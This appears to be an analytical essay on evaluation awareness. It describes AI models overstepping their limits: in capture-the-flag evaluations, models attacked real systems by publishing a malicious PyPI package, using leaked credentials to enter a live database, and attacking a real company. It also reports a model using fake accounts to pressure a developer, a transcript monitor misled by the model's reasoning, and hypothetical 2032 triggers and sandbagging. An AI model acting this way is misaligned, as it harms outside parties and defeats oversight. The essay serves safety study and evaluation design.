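The post's main complaint is that the Mythos 5.2 system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour. This is a strong objection, because if awareness shaped a choice in 43% of the audits, a reader who wants to predict behaviour in use needs to know whether those choices became safer. Running the same scenario with the awareness suppressed, or with the signs of testing removed, would partly answer this.

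### When a model takes the real world for a test

The usual worry is that a model will behave better in a test than in use. In several incidents in 2026, models instead mistook real systems for part of an exercise and damaged them or broke into them.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which its models could have reached the internet. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of information. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. On September 9, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* and disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed because it left out a set of transcripts. A wider search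 of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

The three incidents disclosed in July took place in six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. This figure pools different models and tasks, so it is not the rate for any one model. The six runs also were not independent, since four were runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on the same exercise. All four mistook the same real company for the fictional target, which had nearly the same name.

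Anthropic considers the Claude Mythos 5 case the most worrying. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems, probably all owned by security companies that scan new packages, installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of these systems to enter its owner's live database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To find out whether it could have told that the systems were real, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate instances of the same model. They judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had described the evidence as simulated after 72% of its actions, ignored the question after 27%, and clearly called the evidence real after only 1%.

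In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that account, saying it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements. It now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that the models tried to hide what they had done or pursued any goal beyond the exercise.

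### Rerunning the incidents

Anthropic could investigate these beliefs by sampling, which no court can do with a defendant. Researchers took the transcript up to a chosen moment, changed one detail, and reran the model from there many times.

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. It went on with the plan about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same in 22% of reruns. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the action, but only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

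Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the target in about two thirds of the reruns. A notice forbidding access cut the share to about 23%, and most of those cases involved acts such as reading public pages. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. Testers who measured only whether Opus 4.7 could tell a test from reality would have missed its belief that it had permission, which had more effect on its behaviour.

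A single episode can also look better than the model's usual behaviour. In one incident, an unreleased research model realised that a target was real and stopped. When the researchers reran it from that point, it stopped only about 5% of the time. Anthropic says the original decision may have been luck.

These reruns start partway through an episode, after the model has already made some bad choices, so they measure what it does next but not how often it would reach that point from the beginning. In the longer reruns, a language model supplied the simulated responses.

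Anthropic therefore also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every run with a harmful action, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The conclusion was correct, because this was a simulation, so the result is hard to carry over to real use. The rate in real use would be roughly:

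*rate of harm = chance that the model takes a real situation for a fake one × chance that it does harm when it thinks so*

The simulation can measure the second factor, how often the model does harm when it thinks a situation is fake, but only roughly, because the software running it was trying to draw out bad behaviour. It can't measure the first, how often the model mistakes a real situation for a fake one, because every situation in it is simulated. Suppose a model judges half of the simulated exercises to be fake and does harm in 62% of those and none of the rest, giving 31% overall. If it mistook only one real situation in 100 for a fake, its rate of harm in real situations would be 0.6%. If it mistook nearly all of them, as Mythos 5 did with most of its evidence, the rate would be about 60%. Anthropic suspects that training in simulated environments may bias models towards thinking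 they are in one whenever they are unsure.

Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The model will look too safe if it behaves well because it expects someone to check its work. It will look too dangerous if it causes harm because it thinks no real person can suffer, provided that it can recognise real use.

A similar dispute followed an incident in AISI's testing, in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. More runs of the same test could not settle the disagreement, because both explanations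 predict the same low rate.

Anthropic's audits before release did not warn of the problem. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, slightly worse than Mythos Preview's and better than that of all other earlier Claude models. In the later simulated exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes the miss to a gap in coverage, since it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Because of that gap, the model did not need to hide anything to pass the audits.

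After reading Mythos 5's reasoning, one of the monitors that Anthropic uses to review transcripts afterwards also accepted the model's mistaken belief that the environment was simulated, so it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

### A trigger that testers can't produce

Somebody could have written the tests that were missing in the incidents. In the theoretical worst case, a model behaves well until a condition arises that testers can't produce. Jacob Hilton's example is a model that waits until 2032 to misbehave. Testers can write that date into a prompt, but if the model can tell an invented 2032 from the real one, it will behave well in every test before then.

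A model that misbehaves only when it is not being tested is exactly as likely to produce a clean test run as a harmless model is, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A tester who thinks there is a 1% chance that a model behaves this way should still think so after a billion clean test runs.

Repeated tests can expose a trigger set for 2032 only if some of them fool the model into treating the simulated date as real. If one simulation in 1,000 did so, about 3,000 independent simulations would have a 95% chance of exposing the trigger. If none did, no number of simulations would be enough. This limits what can be proved by tests that find nothing, whether or not present models contain such a trigger.

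The Alignment Research Center hopes to detect such a model by estimating the chance of a catastrophe from the network's internal structure. The method never has to run the model on the input that sets it off, so nobody would need to produce a convincing imitation of 2032. One objection on LessWrong is that any such estimate needs a distribution of inputs, and nobody knows the real one, especially for a future year.

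The objection weakens the estimate as a forecast more than as a warning. Suppose the model always causes a catastrophe in 2032, and the assumed distribution gives inputs from that year a share of one in a million. An accurate method would then estimate the risk at about one in a million, or one in 1,000 if that were the assumed share. Neither figure measures how likely a catastrophe is, but either would reveal the trigger as long as a harmless model scored far lower.

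The assumed distribution still has to include the trigger, or an input close enough to have the same effect, and the people who choose the distribution may not think of it. Widening the distribution to cover nearly everything would add inputs that no user or event will ever produce. A model might fail only on those inputs, and the method would then flag a harmless model, which is the kind of false positive that repeated sampling seemed to avoid. The center's methods are also far from working on trained language models.

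Existing tools for reading a model's internals give weaker evidence. When Anthropic used them on the Mythos 5 transcript, they weakly suggested that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state or expressed more confidence than the model had. One tool describes internal activity in ordinary sentences, but its descriptions can include made-up details. Another gives only scores for single words. Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than these tools, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

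### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers have to decide what to do with models while these questions remain open. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It made separate arguments about misalignment that appears in every context and misalignment that appears only in some, which would include misalignment set off by a hidden trigger. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent forms of misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

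METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

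The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say it made no redactions and they changed none of their conclusions during its review. By September, METR had separately agreed to investigate the cybersecurity incidents with much wider access, including to transcripts from before and after the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

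An argument from limited capabilities has an advantage over an argument from good behaviour, because a model that can't carry out a catastrophic plan is safe in 2032 as well as in a test, whatever it would try to do. But testers have to measure capabilities too, and a model that recognised a test might do worse on purpose. Anthropic judges in its report that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, but says this judgement might be wrong. Developers would also have to make the argument again for each new model, with less room for error as the models become more capable.
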